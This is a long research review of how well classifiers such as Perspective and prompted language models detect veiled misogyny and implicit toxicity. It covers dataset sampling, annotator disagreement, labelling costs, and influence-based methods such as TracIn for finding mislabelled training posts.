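Perspective's scores averaged 0.572 for the explicit classes and 0.493 for the implicit ones, both below the threshold of 0.7 that Strathern and Pfeffer give as Google's recommendation. Perspective gave a score of 0.28 to a calm, sarcastic tweet thanking Heard "for proving that male victims will never be taken seriously".

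The gap between the two averages is smaller than expected, probably because the classes overlap. Tweets in the implicit classes often also contained open insults, which would have raised the class averages. Perspective's average for tweets with only implicit misogyny may therefore be lower than 0.493.

More seriously, the scheme has no category for criticism of Heard that isn't misogynistic. The annotators used "other" for supportive, neutral or advertising tweets. The sample tweet for "taking a position" says that Heard "is not a victim, she is the perpetrator", and the one for "demonstration of power" asks for justice for Depp outside a film studio. Someone who had followed the case and disbelieved Heard could write either tweet without contempt for women. Perspective's low scores for some of these tweets were arguably correct. The study shows clearly that Perspective missed a lot of calmly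 worded hostility to Heard, but it is weaker evidence that it missed misogyny.

Sheppard, Richter and colleagues (2024) built *Biasly* using 10,000 three-sentence excerpts from the subtitles of recent American films. They chose 70% of the excerpts for containing "she", "her", "herself", "woman" or "women", and the rest at random. They avoided social media because they feared that its blatant misogyny would drown out subtler examples in training. Annotators rewrote some of the misogynistic excerpts to remove or reduce the misogyny. Perspective's average score for the originals was 0.32, compared with 0.74 for the originals in ParaDetox, a similar collection of toxic comments and their rewrites.

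DeBERTa v3, a language encoder from 2021, did much better after training on the dataset. It caught 72.5% of the misogynistic excerpts in the test set, and 74.4% of the excerpts it flagged were misogynistic. It wrongly flagged some mentions of female animals, harmless uses of "girl", and violence unrelated to women. It had evidently learned some of the vocabulary associated with misogyny without learning to distinguish misogynistic uses of those words from other uses.

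Luo and colleagues tested models on English and Chinese comments taken from YouTube and two earlier datasets. In English, 88% of the sexist comments were hostile in tone, compared with 42% in Chinese. Their best English result for misogyny was an F1 of 0.87, from the 2022 version of ChatGPT. That was only slightly better than the 0.85 scored by a model called Alpaca, which labelled every comment as misogyny. Alpaca could score that high because the misogyny test used only comments already labelled sexist, most of which were misogynistic.

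The Chinese results are more informative. Both BERT and ChatGPT missed mild or benevolent misogyny more often than hostile misogyny. BERT, after training on the Chinese comments, missed 47% of the mild kind and 31% of the hostile kind. ChatGPT missed only 20% and 7%, but largely because it labeled most of the sexist comments misogynistic, whether or not they were. Among comments that were sexist in other ways, it wrongly labeled 64% of the mild ones and 75% of the hostile ones as misogynistic.

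### Whether language models understand it

A classifier can correctly flag a post as misogynistic but for the wrong reason. To test for this, Muti and colleagues gave language models posts that people had already judged misogynistic and asked which of the 13 social dynamics each one expressed. They used 500 English posts, mostly from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, and 400 Italian Facebook comments. They tried nine small models but excluded one from the scoring because its answers were rarely in a usable form.

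GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, did best with the basic prompt. Its macro-F1 was 0.134 in English and 0.216 in Italian, compared with 0.078 and 0.063 for a baseline that always chooses the two most common categories. Adding the annotators' full guidelines to the prompt lowered its scores to 0.115 and 0.116. The same guidelines raised Qwen2.5-7B's English score from 0.091 to 0.164.

The models often seemed to match words instead of meanings. One labelled the sentence "You can't blame them for being stupid" as victim blaming, apparently because of the word "blame". A post beginning "the next girl to reject me" was labelled as rejection of feminism.

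These scores understate how well GPT-4o-mini interpreted the posts. The 13 categories overlap, and even the expert annotators often disagreed, with an average kappa of 0.46 in English and 0.34 in Italian. Muti and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to explain the posts and checked 100 answers in each language. The explanation was right for 76 English posts and 62 Italian ones, and the model got at least one category right for 64 English posts and 61 Italian ones. It handled some jokes well, including one about the missing "e" in "woman", which supposedly stands for "equal". But it failed on a post whose writer says hello to a feminist and gets a court date, missing the implication that feminists make false accusations.

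An earlier paper by Muti and others, *Language is Scary When Over-Analyzed* (2024), prompted models to supply the missing step between a post and the insult it implies. This method borrows from argumentation theory, which studies the premises that speakers leave unstated. The models mostly filled the gap with common stereotypes about women instead of reasoning from the post. This will often produce the right answer, since misogynistic posts tend to rely on them. But it will also lead models to find stereotypes in posts that don't contain them, and it will fail when the insult depends on a particular event or person.

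Crescenzi and colleagues tried to supply that background by giving Llama-3.1-8B the headline above each Italian comment, then adding passages from Wikipedia, a slang dictionary or two books on misogyny. With English prompts, the headline alone raised recall from 0.77 to 0.89. With Italian prompts, recall was 0.87 with the headline alone and 0.92 with the books added. On English posts, which came without headlines, the books lowered recall from 0.97 to 0.72. Crescenzi and colleagues suggest that the English posts need less outside knowledge because many are explicit jokes or contain slurs.

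Every post in both collections was misogynistic, so these figures don't measure false alarms, and a model that always answered "yes" would have had perfect recall. The explanations are a better guide to the model's performance. Two of the researchers rated them from 0 to 2 without knowing which system had written them. On the Italian comments, the model's explanations averaged 0.59 with only the headline and 0.93 with the books. Even when the model was flagging 89% of the comments, its explanations were usually vague or wrong, so moderators who have to justify a decision could not rely on them.

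These models are small and date from 2024. Far stronger ones are now available, but there are few results for them. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest language model in its comparison, on sexism in several dialects of Arabic. The model's errors depended partly on the definition of sexism in the prompt. Under the human annotators' definition, which covered only sexism against women, one of its 89 false alarms involved criticism of men. When the researchers switched to a definition that did not mention women, the model raised 115 new false alarms, 22 of which involved criticism of men. Those 22 answers were reasonable under the definition the model had received, so a better model would not necessarily have avoided them.

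### What the guidelines decide

Deligianni and colleagues tested the effect of definitions more directly. They wrote annotation guidelines based on psychological research, covering benevolent sexism, denial of inequality, backlash against feminism and the particular stereotypes women of colour face. Three annotators used the guidelines to label posts from four Reddit forums, including one for men's rights and one for feminism. The dataset is small, with 224 misogynistic posts, or 43% of the total.

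They compared their guidelines with a scheme that Ella Guest and colleagues published in 2021, which focuses on slurs, threats, claims of inferiority and attacks on individual women. Three open models from 2024 (Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and Qwen2) labelled both teams' datasets with each set of guidelines and without any. The models also labelled 93 statements adapted from the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, Glick and Fiske's questionnaire for measuring hostile and benevolent sexism. The table gives the models' macro-F1 scores in the order listed above.

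| Test set | No guidelines | Guest guidelines | Psychology-based guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest dataset | 0.71, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.93, 0.92 | 0.85, 0.82, 0.90 |
| Deligianni dataset | 0.47, 0.53, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.47, 0.44 | 0.59, 0.60, 0.57 |
| Inventory statements | 0.77, 0.68, 0.65 | 0.52, 0.61, 0.55 | 0.61, 0.76, 0.68 |

Each set of guidelines did best on the dataset labelled by its own authors. This would be expected if the labels partly depend on the guidelines, and it does not show that either set is correct. The inventory is a fairer test because its labels come from an established questionnaire, although it favours guidelines that draw on the same theory. The psychology-based guidelines beat Guest's on the inventory for all three models, but Llama did best with no guidelines.

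Deligianni and colleagues attribute the low scores on their dataset to the models applying a mainstream definition of misogyny, which is closer to Guest's. That may be part of the reason, but some of the gap may also come from differences in instruction. The models received only a short summary of the guidelines, written by another language model, while the human annotators had the full document, a training session and weekly meetings.

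### Who should label

Researchers can choose from three main groups: experts, crowdworkers and the women the posts target. The studies here do not compare all three on the same posts, so the evidence for choosing any one group is indirect.

Experts know the codes and the theory, but they do not agree especially often. Sheppard and colleagues hired ten people with training in linguistics or gender studies, whose agreement was 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Guest and colleagues' annotators reached 0.48. Deligianni and colleagues' annotators, two student volunteers and a lab assistant, reached 0.68 after training. Kappas from different datasets are not strictly comparable, but detailed guidelines may matter more than credentials. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, though. If the guidelines simply define a disputed kind of post as misogynistic,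 annotators will mostly agree about it even if the label is wrong.

Crowdworkers cost less and are closer to ordinary readers, but they are less likely to know a forum's codes. Reviewers will also reject some of what they flag, as happened with Latent Hatred. The trained assistants on that project did not recheck the tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as not hateful, so nobody knows how many coded tweets the crowdworkers missed.

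The argument for asking women to label posts is that they notice more of the subtle sexism. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) cites research which found that hostile sexism was easier to identify, especially for men, and that women were more attuned to subtler forms. A mostly male group of annotators would therefore tend to label subtle sexism as harmless, and a classifier trained on those labels would learn to do the same. But women can hold sexist beliefs too. Deligianni and colleagues warn their annotators about this, and Luo and colleagues report that women wrote a notable share of the misogyny in their Chinese data. Other women may also miss what the woman a post is about would recognize, because only she may know that a polite comment refers to something she has been harassed over for months.

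The rule for combining votes can matter as much as the choice of annotators. Sheppard and colleagues counted an excerpt as misogynistic if any of its three annotators did, so that a majority could not override the one person who had spotted something subtle. This produced 3,159 misogynistic excerpts from 5,600 positive votes. Given those totals, a majority rule would have produced between about 1,200 and 2,400.

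The rule also changes how good the classifier looks. In its best run, DeBERTa missed 85 excerpts labelled misogynistic. Only one of the three expert annotators had objected to 69 of them, and all three had objected to just one. The classifier missed very few of the excerpts that the experts agreed on. The annotators disagreed about whether the 69 were misogynistic, so these could be the subtlest misogyny in the dataset or simply doubtful labels.

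Information about where people disagree would help determine which posts a classifier should leave to a human. In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) trained the 2024 model GPT-4o to detect sexism and used its answers only for the half of the posts on which it seemed most reliable. When their measure of reliability included the actual agreement among annotators, the model was right on 96.2% of that half. New posts have no annotators, so agreement has to be predicted from the text. With predicted agreement, accuracy was 88.7%, barely above the 87.9% they got using the model's confidence alone.

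In *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias* (2020), Anjalie Field and Yulia Tsvetkov looked for bias without using labels for it. They trained a classifier to guess from a comment whether the person it addressed was a woman or a man. If the classifier confidently guesses "woman", the comment probably contains something that people say mainly to women, which may be a sign of bias. To stop the classifier from relying on the topic, they matched posts by women with similar posts by men, and they trained it to ignore other giveaways. Among the comments it flagged, those addressed to female politicians contained a mixture of criticisms, while those addressed to other well-known women focused on appearance and sex. The method can find patterns that annotators would overlook, but someone still has to judge whether a comment is sexist or merely typical of what women receive.

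For most purposes it makes sense to use trained annotators, including plenty of women, and to publish every annotator's vote instead of a single label for each post. A site that deletes posts automatically could then train its classifier on posts that most annotators flagged as misogynistic, and a site that sends posts to a moderator could also include those that only one annotator flagged.

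## Why classifiers miss veiled toxicity

The usual explanation is that the training data is at fault. Han and Tsvetkov give a short version of it, and as an argument it has three premises:

1. Researchers often gathered training posts by searching for abusive words, so the posts include little veiled abuse.
2. Annotators labelled many of the veiled posts that did get in as harmless.
3. A classifier learns whatever surface features separate the posts with one label from the posts with the other.

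If all three are true, a classifier will learn to flag abusive words and let veiled abuse through. This argument fits some older datasets well, but newer datasets and models less well.

### How researchers gathered the posts

*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) describes a typical keyword search. The researchers collected tweets containing terms that internet users had identified as hate speech, then had crowdworkers label about 25,000 of them. A veiled post could enter the dataset only if it contained one of those terms. The terms were a poor guide even to open hate, since most of the tweets were merely offensive or harmless and only 5% were labeled hate speech by a majority of workers.

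*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) estimates how much hate speech keyword searches miss. It counts the hateful posts without a known hate word for every 100 hateful posts with one. A dataset built entirely from a list of hate words scores zero by definition. One that combined keyword search with random sampling scored 10.4, and the paper's own dataset, which did not use hate words as a filter, scored 14.6.

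Other researchers searched for topics that tend to attract abuse, and their datasets look quite different. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) compared six popular datasets in *Detection of Abusive Language*. For each dataset, they counted how many abusive posts contained a word from a list of abusive terms, then trained and tested the same simple classifier on it.

| Dataset | Source | Sampling | Abusive posts with an abusive word | Macro-F1 |
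|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | Near-random | 76.9% | 0.88 |
| Founta | Twitter | Near-random | 75.9% | 0.87 |
| Razavi | Various | Near-random | 64.7% | 0.83 |
| Warner | Various | By topic | 51.3% | 0.72 |
| Waseem | Twitter | By topic | 44.4% | 0.81 |
| Kumar | Facebook | By topic | 32.7% | 0.70 |

The first premise is wrong about the datasets gathered by topic, which have a larger share of veiled abuse than the near-random ones. It is also doubtful for Perspective, because Han and Tsvetkov note that its training data included Wikipedia discussions. The Wikipedia dataset in the table combines a random sample with comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. Its creators did not use a slur list to choose comments, but 77% of the abusive ones contain an abusive word.

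Open abuse may be more common, or annotators may notice it more easily. Wiegand and colleagues raised this question in 2019 and wrote in 2021 that nobody yet knew the answer.

Some newer datasets don't use slur lists. *ParsHate* sampled 500 random Persian tweets from each year and another 500 spread evenly across the range of a hate classifier's scores. *What Majority Labels Hide* collected Arabic comments on YouTube videos about subjects such as marriage, work and women's appearance. Encoders trained on these comments still missed implicit sexism, including comments that prescribe how women should behave.

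Avoiding slur lists evidently isn't enough, although the test was imperfect. The encoders were trained on only about 4,600 comments. The researchers also used a small language model to pick out likely sexism for labelling, so any kind of sexism the model missed will be scarcer in the dataset than on YouTube.

### Veiled posts with a harmless label

Some of the best evidence of mislabelling comes from a Jigsaw study, *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing* (Nario, Lees and colleagues, 2021). The researchers selected comments about identity groups from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites. These comments had low Perspective scores, and some of the original raters, but no more than 40%, had called them toxic, so a majority vote would label them all harmless. New raters then judged them using instructions that explained covert toxicity. Of about 316,000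 ratings, 38.1% were "covertly offensive", 10.8% "overtly offensive" and 49.7% "not offensive".

This does not mean that half of all harmless labels are wrong, because Nario and colleagues deliberately chose comments on which the first raters had disagreed. They also asked the new raters whether they could think of a community that might find the text derogatory, and a rater who tries can think of one for almost any comment about a group.

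Instructions affect how well raters spot toxicity, though. In an early version of the task, raters missed the test comment "Peter is an idiot" 43% of the time. Adding two questions for them to consider beforehand cut this to 5%. If crowdworkers can overlook an insult this plain, they will probably overlook many implied ones.

Training on the new labels helped only slightly. A BERT model trained on them had an AUC of 0.59 on held-out comments, compared with 0.52 for one trained only on the ordinary toxicity labels. The gap was larger on low-scoring posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus (0.78 against 0.67), so the labels contained some information about veiled abuse.

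Trained annotators also find this kind of material difficult. In *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild* (Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues, 2019), three trained annotators sorted 200 accounts of microaggressions, written by the people who experienced them, into four themes. Fleiss' kappa was 0.46, even though the annotators only had to decide what kind of microaggression each account described. In *ParsHate*, kappa was 0.69 for whether a tweet was hateful but 0.51 for implicit hate. About 16% of the implicitly hateful tweets needed discussion to settle the label, compared with 6% of the explicit ones.

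Annotators can disagree without anyone making a mistake. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that annotators' identities, experiences and beliefs shape how they read a post, so their disagreements are not just noise. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, annotators split on 34.1% of the Arabic comments, but they averaged 98.3% on test comments with a clear answer and repeated their own earlier label 93.4% of the time. They were evidently paying attention but had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. Among the three Moroccan annotators, one labelled 33% of the comments sexist and another 55%.

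The differences are not always in the expected direction either. Breitfeller and colleagues predicted that women and non-binary raters would find gender-based microaggressions more offensive than men would. On average they did, but in many cases the men were more offended. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* also cites a study in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, the opposite of what we would expect from the second premise.

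If a rater labels a post non-toxic because she doesn't know what a code word means, her label is an error, and explaining the word will usually change it. But if she understands the post and doesn't find it demeaning, changing her label replaces her judgement with somebody else's, which is a policy choice rather than a correction. A developer may have good reasons for making that choice.

### What the classifier learns from the labels

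A classifier can learn to pass veiled abuse even if a fair number of annotators object to it. Suppose a model cannot tell n posts apart and gives them all the same score p, and that k of them have the label "abusive". Their total cross-entropy loss is

−k ln(p) − (n − k) ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = k/n. If each post has one annotator, who has a 30% chance of objecting, training pushes the score towards 0.3. If three annotators vote independently and the majority decides, the share labelled abusive falls to 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier passes every one of these posts in both cases.

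Training on the share of votes instead of the majority label would keep the target at 0.3, which preserves more information but is still below the threshold. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, training on vote shares brought the encoders' scores closer to the annotators' votes on disputed comments but lowered accuracy somewhat on undisputed ones.

How researchers gather training posts affects which posts a classifier treats as similar. The Waseem dataset includes many tweets about women as football commentators, and words like "football" and "announcer" appear almost exclusively in its abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but at most 5% were.

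This helps explain why classifiers score so high on the Waseem dataset in the table, despite all its veiled abuse. When Wiegand and colleagues removed just 25 topic words, macro-F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.75. A classifier trained on Waseem scored only 0.53 to 0.62 on the other five datasets. A classifier could also do well by recognising the style of two accounts, which had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets.

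The Social Bias Inference Corpus has different shortcuts, and a classifier can score well on it by flagging the question-and-answer joke format or the name of a group. Wiegand and colleagues found in 2021 that over 80% of the corpus's question-and-answer jokes were abusive, as were 67% of its posts mentioning women and 94% of those mentioning Jews.

These results support the third premise, but they also show that classifiers can learn features other than abusive words. A classifier that relies on slurs will miss "So you make the coffee and he does the work?", which Perspective scored at 0.07 in Breitfeller and colleagues' test. One trained on the football tweets may catch a sexist remark about a commentator, but it will also flag harmless tweets about the match.

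The third premise is weaker for models already trained on vast amounts of ordinary text, because they have probably processed the common stereotypes many times before any training on toxicity labels. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) argues that the meaning of some implicit hate has been public knowledge for so long that even simple classifiers can detect it.

Still, a model can represent a stereotype without classifying it as abuse. Nario and colleagues' BERT model had this kind of pretraining, but when trained on ordinary toxicity labels, it ranked covert toxicity barely better than chance. Prompted large language models can have the opposite problem. On the Arabic comments, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged religious advice about modesty and neutral debate about gender roles.

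### The cost of a random sample

Carefully labeling a random sample of posts to remedy this would take a lot of work. If one post in 200 is veiled abuse, finding 1,000 examples takes about 200,000 labels, even with only one annotator per post.

The rate of one in 200 is illustrative, but studies have measured rates for hate speech of all kinds. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) sampled tweets from a single day in September 2022 and found that an average of 0.29% were hateful across eight languages. *NaijaHate* (2024) reports 0.16% for a random sample of about 30,000 Nigerian tweets. Both figures include open hate, so one in 200 is probably too high for implicit hate on Twitter, although counting veiled abuse of individuals would raise the rate.

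Veiled abuse can be much more common on some forums. Breitfeller and colleagues checked 200 random posts from Reddit forums where gender often comes up and found that six (3%) were microaggressions. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

The table shows the cost of finding 1,000 examples at each rate, with three annotators per post. The lower price is the 4 cents per post that Breitfeller and colleagues paid crowdworkers. The higher price is 20 cents, based on Tonneau and colleagues' assumption that a professional moderator earns $20 an hour and reviews 100 tweets in that time.

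| What the rate covers | Rate | Posts needed | Cost at 4 cents | Cost at 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microaggressions, Reddit gender forums | 3% | 33,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Veiled abuse, illustrative | 0.5% | 200,000 | $24,000 | $120,000 |
| All hate, Twitter in eight languages | 0.29% | 345,000 | $41,000 | $207,000 |
| All hate, Nigerian Twitter | 0.16% | 625,000 | $75,000 | $375,000 |

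A large company could afford any of these sums, but most university researchers could not, especially if they needed a new sample for each language or whenever the codes changed. Such a search can also yield very little. In what Tonneau and colleagues describe as the largest manual annotation effort in hate speech research, 36 annotators produced 1.6 million labels for 540,000 tweets and found only about 2,000 hateful ones, including both open and veiled hate. The main English sample of 45,000 tweets contained 114 hateful ones.

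Rarity also makes the labels less trustworthy, for the same reason it lowers a classifier's precision. If annotators recognised all 1,000 veiled posts in a sample of 200,000 but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, two thirds of the flagged posts would be harmless. Tonneau and colleagues dealt with this by having one researcher review every tweet that any annotator had called hateful. That would be harder for veiled abuse, because a second reader may be no more reliable than the first.

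It is cheaper to have a classifier choose which posts people read. Breitfeller and colleagues trained two classifiers on an initial round of ratings, one to predict how offensive a post was and the other to predict whether men and other raters would disagree about it. Crowdworkers rated the 2,000 posts that scored highest, and the researchers then checked the 120 with the largest disagreements. Of these, 13 (10.8%) were microaggressions, compared with 3% of the random posts.

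That is a clear improvement, but 13 examples are far too few to train a classifier, and this kind of search tends to find posts that resemble those already labelled. Han and Tsvetkov instead searched among the training posts that had led a classifier to make its mistakes.

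## Using a student model to find hidden examples

Outsiders could not search all of Perspective's training data for the posts behind its mistakes, so Han and Tsvetkov trained a student model to make the same mistakes on posts they could access. They then took some veiled offences that the student missed and estimated which of its training posts had contributed most to those misses. They expected many of these posts to be veiled offences too, because Perspective had classed them as non-toxic and the student had learned to do the same.

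### Choosing the posts

The posts came from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the source of the slow-driver joke. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) collected its 44,671 posts for *Social Bias Frames* from places where they expected to find bias. Almost 14,000 came from three Reddit forums for dark or offensive jokes, and 2,011 were possible microaggressions that Breitfeller and colleagues had gathered. Another 16,688 were tweets from three older datasets of abuse. The remaining 12,039 came from the far-right sites Gab and Stormfront and from Reddit forums including r/Incels and r/MensRights.

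Three crowdworkers in the United States or Canada labelled each post. They marked whether it could offend anyone, whether the writer meant to offend, whether it was lewd and whether it targeted a group. If a post targeted a group, they named the group, guessed whether the writer belonged to it, and wrote down what the post implied about the group. For example, "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" implies that women are less qualified. Pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive.

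Han and Tsvetkov made three sets from this corpus. The overt set contained offensive posts that Perspective scored above 0.8. For the veiled set, they wanted posts that people found offensive but Perspective rated no worse than ordinary conversation. They counted each worker's "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, and kept posts that averaged above 0.5 and targeted at least one group.

To decide how low a Perspective score had to be, the researchers scored 10,000 random Reddit posts, which averaged about 0.17. They then took offensive posts in order, starting with the lowest score, until the average of those taken reached 0.17. For example, if the five lowest scores were 0.05, 0.11, 0.17, 0.23 and 0.29, all five posts would qualify because their average is 0.17, even though two of them scored higher.

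The harmless set came from posts that the workers had called inoffensive, chosen in the same way. The veiled and harmless sets therefore have the same average Perspective score, and that score alone cannot separate them well.

| Set | Crowdworkers' view | Perspective score | Label given to the student | Training posts | Test posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veiled | Offensive to a group | Average 0.17 | Harmless | 2,000 | 1,000 |
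| Harmless | Not offensive | Average 0.17 | Harmless | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Overt | Offensive | Above 0.8 | Toxic | 2,000 | 1,000 |

They kept another 100 veiled posts as the probing set, the known offences from which the search starts.

The veiled set contains some noise. Han and Tsvetkov print 20 random posts from it, including five that the workers had marked as offensive to women. Most of the 20 are plainly demeaning, but one is a complaint about a bank teller who kept guessing at the writer's ethnic origin. The workers presumably marked it as offensive because of what the teller said, but the post itself isn't toxic by the meaning definition. In the search results below, finding such a post counts as a success.

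### Copying the blind spot

The student was BERT-base, the encoder with 768-number embeddings and about 110 million parameters. Training it on the 12,000 posts took about ten minutes on one graphics card. It learned from Perspective's pass-or-flag labels, not its scores.

On the test posts, the student flagged 97.2% of the overt offences but only 1.2% of the veiled ones, and it correctly passed 99.6% of the harmless posts. Han and Tsvetkov conclude that it mimics Perspective accurately, which is true for these posts. However, the test was easy, because every post either scored above 0.8 or came from a set that averaged 0.17. The results are therefore weak evidence of how closely the student follows Perspective on borderline posts.

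The student may also miss veiled offences for different reasons than Perspective did. The student missed them after training on 2,000 similar posts labelled "harmless", whereas Perspective may have missed some because of a misspelling or an unfamiliar style of joke. This difference would be a serious weakness in an audit, but it matters less in a search for more veiled offences.

### Four ways to rank the training posts

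Han and Tsvetkov compared four measures of influence. In the formulas below, t is a training post, q is a probe, L is the student's loss on a post and ∇L is the gradient of that loss.

The simplest is the embedding product:

I(t, q) = e(t) · e(q)

Here e is the student's embedding of a post, which is a list of numbers. The dot means multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry and adding the results. The product tends to be high when the student represents the two posts similarly, and it does not use their labels.

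Training loss ignores the probes instead:

I(t) = L(t)

The idea comes from active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that people label. If the student has trained on a post and its prediction still differs from the post's label, the label may be wrong. Among posts labelled "harmless", the loss rises with the student's toxicity score, so ranking them by loss or by toxicity score gives the same order.

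The gradient product uses both the probes and the labels. It comes from a method called TracIn, which *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives from the way training updates a model's weights. A training step on post t changes the weights by −η∇L(t), where η is the step size. If the step is small, it lowers the loss on probe q by about η∇L(q) · ∇L(t). Learning from the post therefore makes the model surer of the probe's label when the two gradients point in similar directions, and less sure when they point in opposite directions.

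Adding up these changes over every step that used post t gives its total influence on the probe. That would mean replaying the whole of training, so Garima and colleagues use a few checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way:

I(t, q) = Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ(t) · ∇Lᵢ(q)

Han and Tsvetkov saved three checkpoints, one after each pass through the training posts, and gave them equal weight. Using only some checkpoints can make the estimate less accurate (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

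The last measure, the influence function, asks a slightly different question. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it from statistics to estimate what would happen if a developer removed one training example and trained the model again. In the form that Han and Tsvetkov use, it is

I(t, q) = ∇L(q) · H⁻¹∇L(t)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. If a small change to a weight would greatly raise the loss on the other training posts, removing one post will not move that weight far, so multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the influence that passes through it. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) explain that removing a training example with a positive score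 should make the model less confident in its prediction, while removing one with a negative score should make it more confident.

Koh and Liang showed how this can explain an error. Before training a model to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, they removed most of the children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many other children. When they traced one of these mistakes, they found that each of the four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence on it as the next most influential patient.

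That model had 127 inputs. For BERT-base, the Hessian would have about 12 quadrillion entries, so Han and Tsvetkov approximated its effect without constructing the full matrix. They report a time of 15 minutes for each pair of training post and probe, but presumably mean each probe, since a million pairs at that rate would take almost 30 years.

### An example by hand, and why the probe gets the wrong label

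Both gradient-based measures need a label for the probe. Han and Tsvetkov use the incorrect label, "harmless", because they want to find the training posts that made the student call the probe harmless.

For example, a student with two-number embeddings might have weights of 1 and −1, with the constant b fixed at zero. A probe with the embedding (1, 2) then has a total of −1 and a score of 0.27, so the student passes it. The gradient for the final layer is (p − y)x, as before. With the wrong label, y is 0, so the probe's gradient is 0.27 × (1, 2), or (0.27, 0.54).

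The student has three training posts:

| Training post | Label | Embedding | Score | Gradient | Loss | Embedding product | Gradient product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veiled offence | Harmless | (2, 2) | 0.50 | (1.00, 1.00) | 0.69 | 6 | 0.81 |
| Harmless post | Harmless | (1, 3) | 0.12 | (0.12, 0.36) | 0.13 | 7 | 0.22 |
| Overt offence | Toxic | (3, 1) | 0.88 | (−0.36, −0.12) | 0.13 | 5 | −0.16 |

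For the veiled offence, the gradient product is 0.27 × 1 + 0.54 × 1, or 0.81. The embedding product ranks the harmless post first because its embedding matches the probe's slightly better, but the gradient product ranks the veiled offence well ahead because the student's prediction was much further from that post's label, which made its gradient larger.

One training step on the veiled offence, with a step size of 0.1, changes the weights to 0.9 and −1.1. The probe's score falls from 0.27 to 0.21, and its loss under the label "harmless" falls by 0.072. This is close to the fall of 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.081, estimated from the gradient product.

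With the correct label, the probe's gradient would be (0.27 − 1) × (1, 2), which points the opposite way. The three gradient products would become −2.19, −0.61 and 0.44, and the overt offence would come first. The ranking would instead show which training post did most to help the student catch the probe.

The influence function also accounts for the curvature of the loss, using the Hessian. Suppose the curvature is 4 along the first weight and 1 along the second. The veiled offence's score becomes 0.27/4 + 0.54, or 0.61, because the other posts constrain the first weight more tightly.

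### How many veiled offences the search found

For each probe, Han and Tsvetkov ranked the training posts by influence. They then averaged each post's rank over all 100 probes and counted the veiled offences near the top. They chose among the 10,000 posts labelled "harmless", 2,000 of which were veiled offences, so a random choice would be right a fifth of the time.

| Method | Top 500 | Top 1,000 | Top 1,500 | Top 2,000 |
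|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| Embedding product | 162 | 303 | 445 | 570 |
| Influence function | 259 | 472 | 647 | 806 |
| Training loss | 267 | 464 | 634 | 775 |
| Gradient product | 290 | 563 | 777 | 961 |

The gradient product did best at every depth. A moderator who read its top 500 posts would find a veiled offence in 58% of them, and one who read the top 2,000 would find almost half of all the veiled offences in the pool. The rate fell further down the ranking, to 37% (184 veiled offences) in the last 500 of those 2,000 posts.

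The result for training loss is more surprising. The student flags hardly any veiled offences, yet more than half of the 500 "harmless" posts that it scores as most toxic are veiled offences. It evidently learned some difference between veiled offences and harmless posts, but not enough to score most of the offences above the threshold. The difference could be in meaning or in something shallower, such as format. Wiegand and colleagues found that most of the question-and-answer jokes in this corpus are abusive, so a student that gives jokes in that format slightly higher scores would do better than random selection.

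### What the probes contribute

Training loss found 775 veiled offences in its top 2,000 posts without any probes, and the gradient product found 961 with them. The probes may not account for all of the 186 extra finds, because the gradient product also used three checkpoints, while training loss used only the finished student. By the end of training, a model may have partly memorised its wrong labels, which lowers the loss on the posts the search is meant to find. The influence function used the probes but only the finished student, and it did about as well as training loss. A fairer comparison would rank posts by their average loss over the three checkpoints.

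The mathematics also suggests that the probes matter less than they seem to. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) shows that these measures split into three factors: how much the model's output on the training post affects the loss there, how similar the two posts are in the model's representation, and how much the model's output on the probe affects the probe's loss. In the example above, the gradient product for the veiled offence is 0.50 × 6 × 0.27, where 6 is the embedding product and 0.50 and 0.27 are the student's errors on the two posts. The error on the training post does not depend on the probe, so a post labelled harmless on which the student has a large error will tend to rank highly whichever probe Han and Tsvetkov use.

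Garima and colleagues note that misclassified training examples have large gradients and appear as strong influences on many different test examples. They filter these examples out when explaining a particular prediction, whereas Han and Tsvetkov want to find posts that conflict with their labels.

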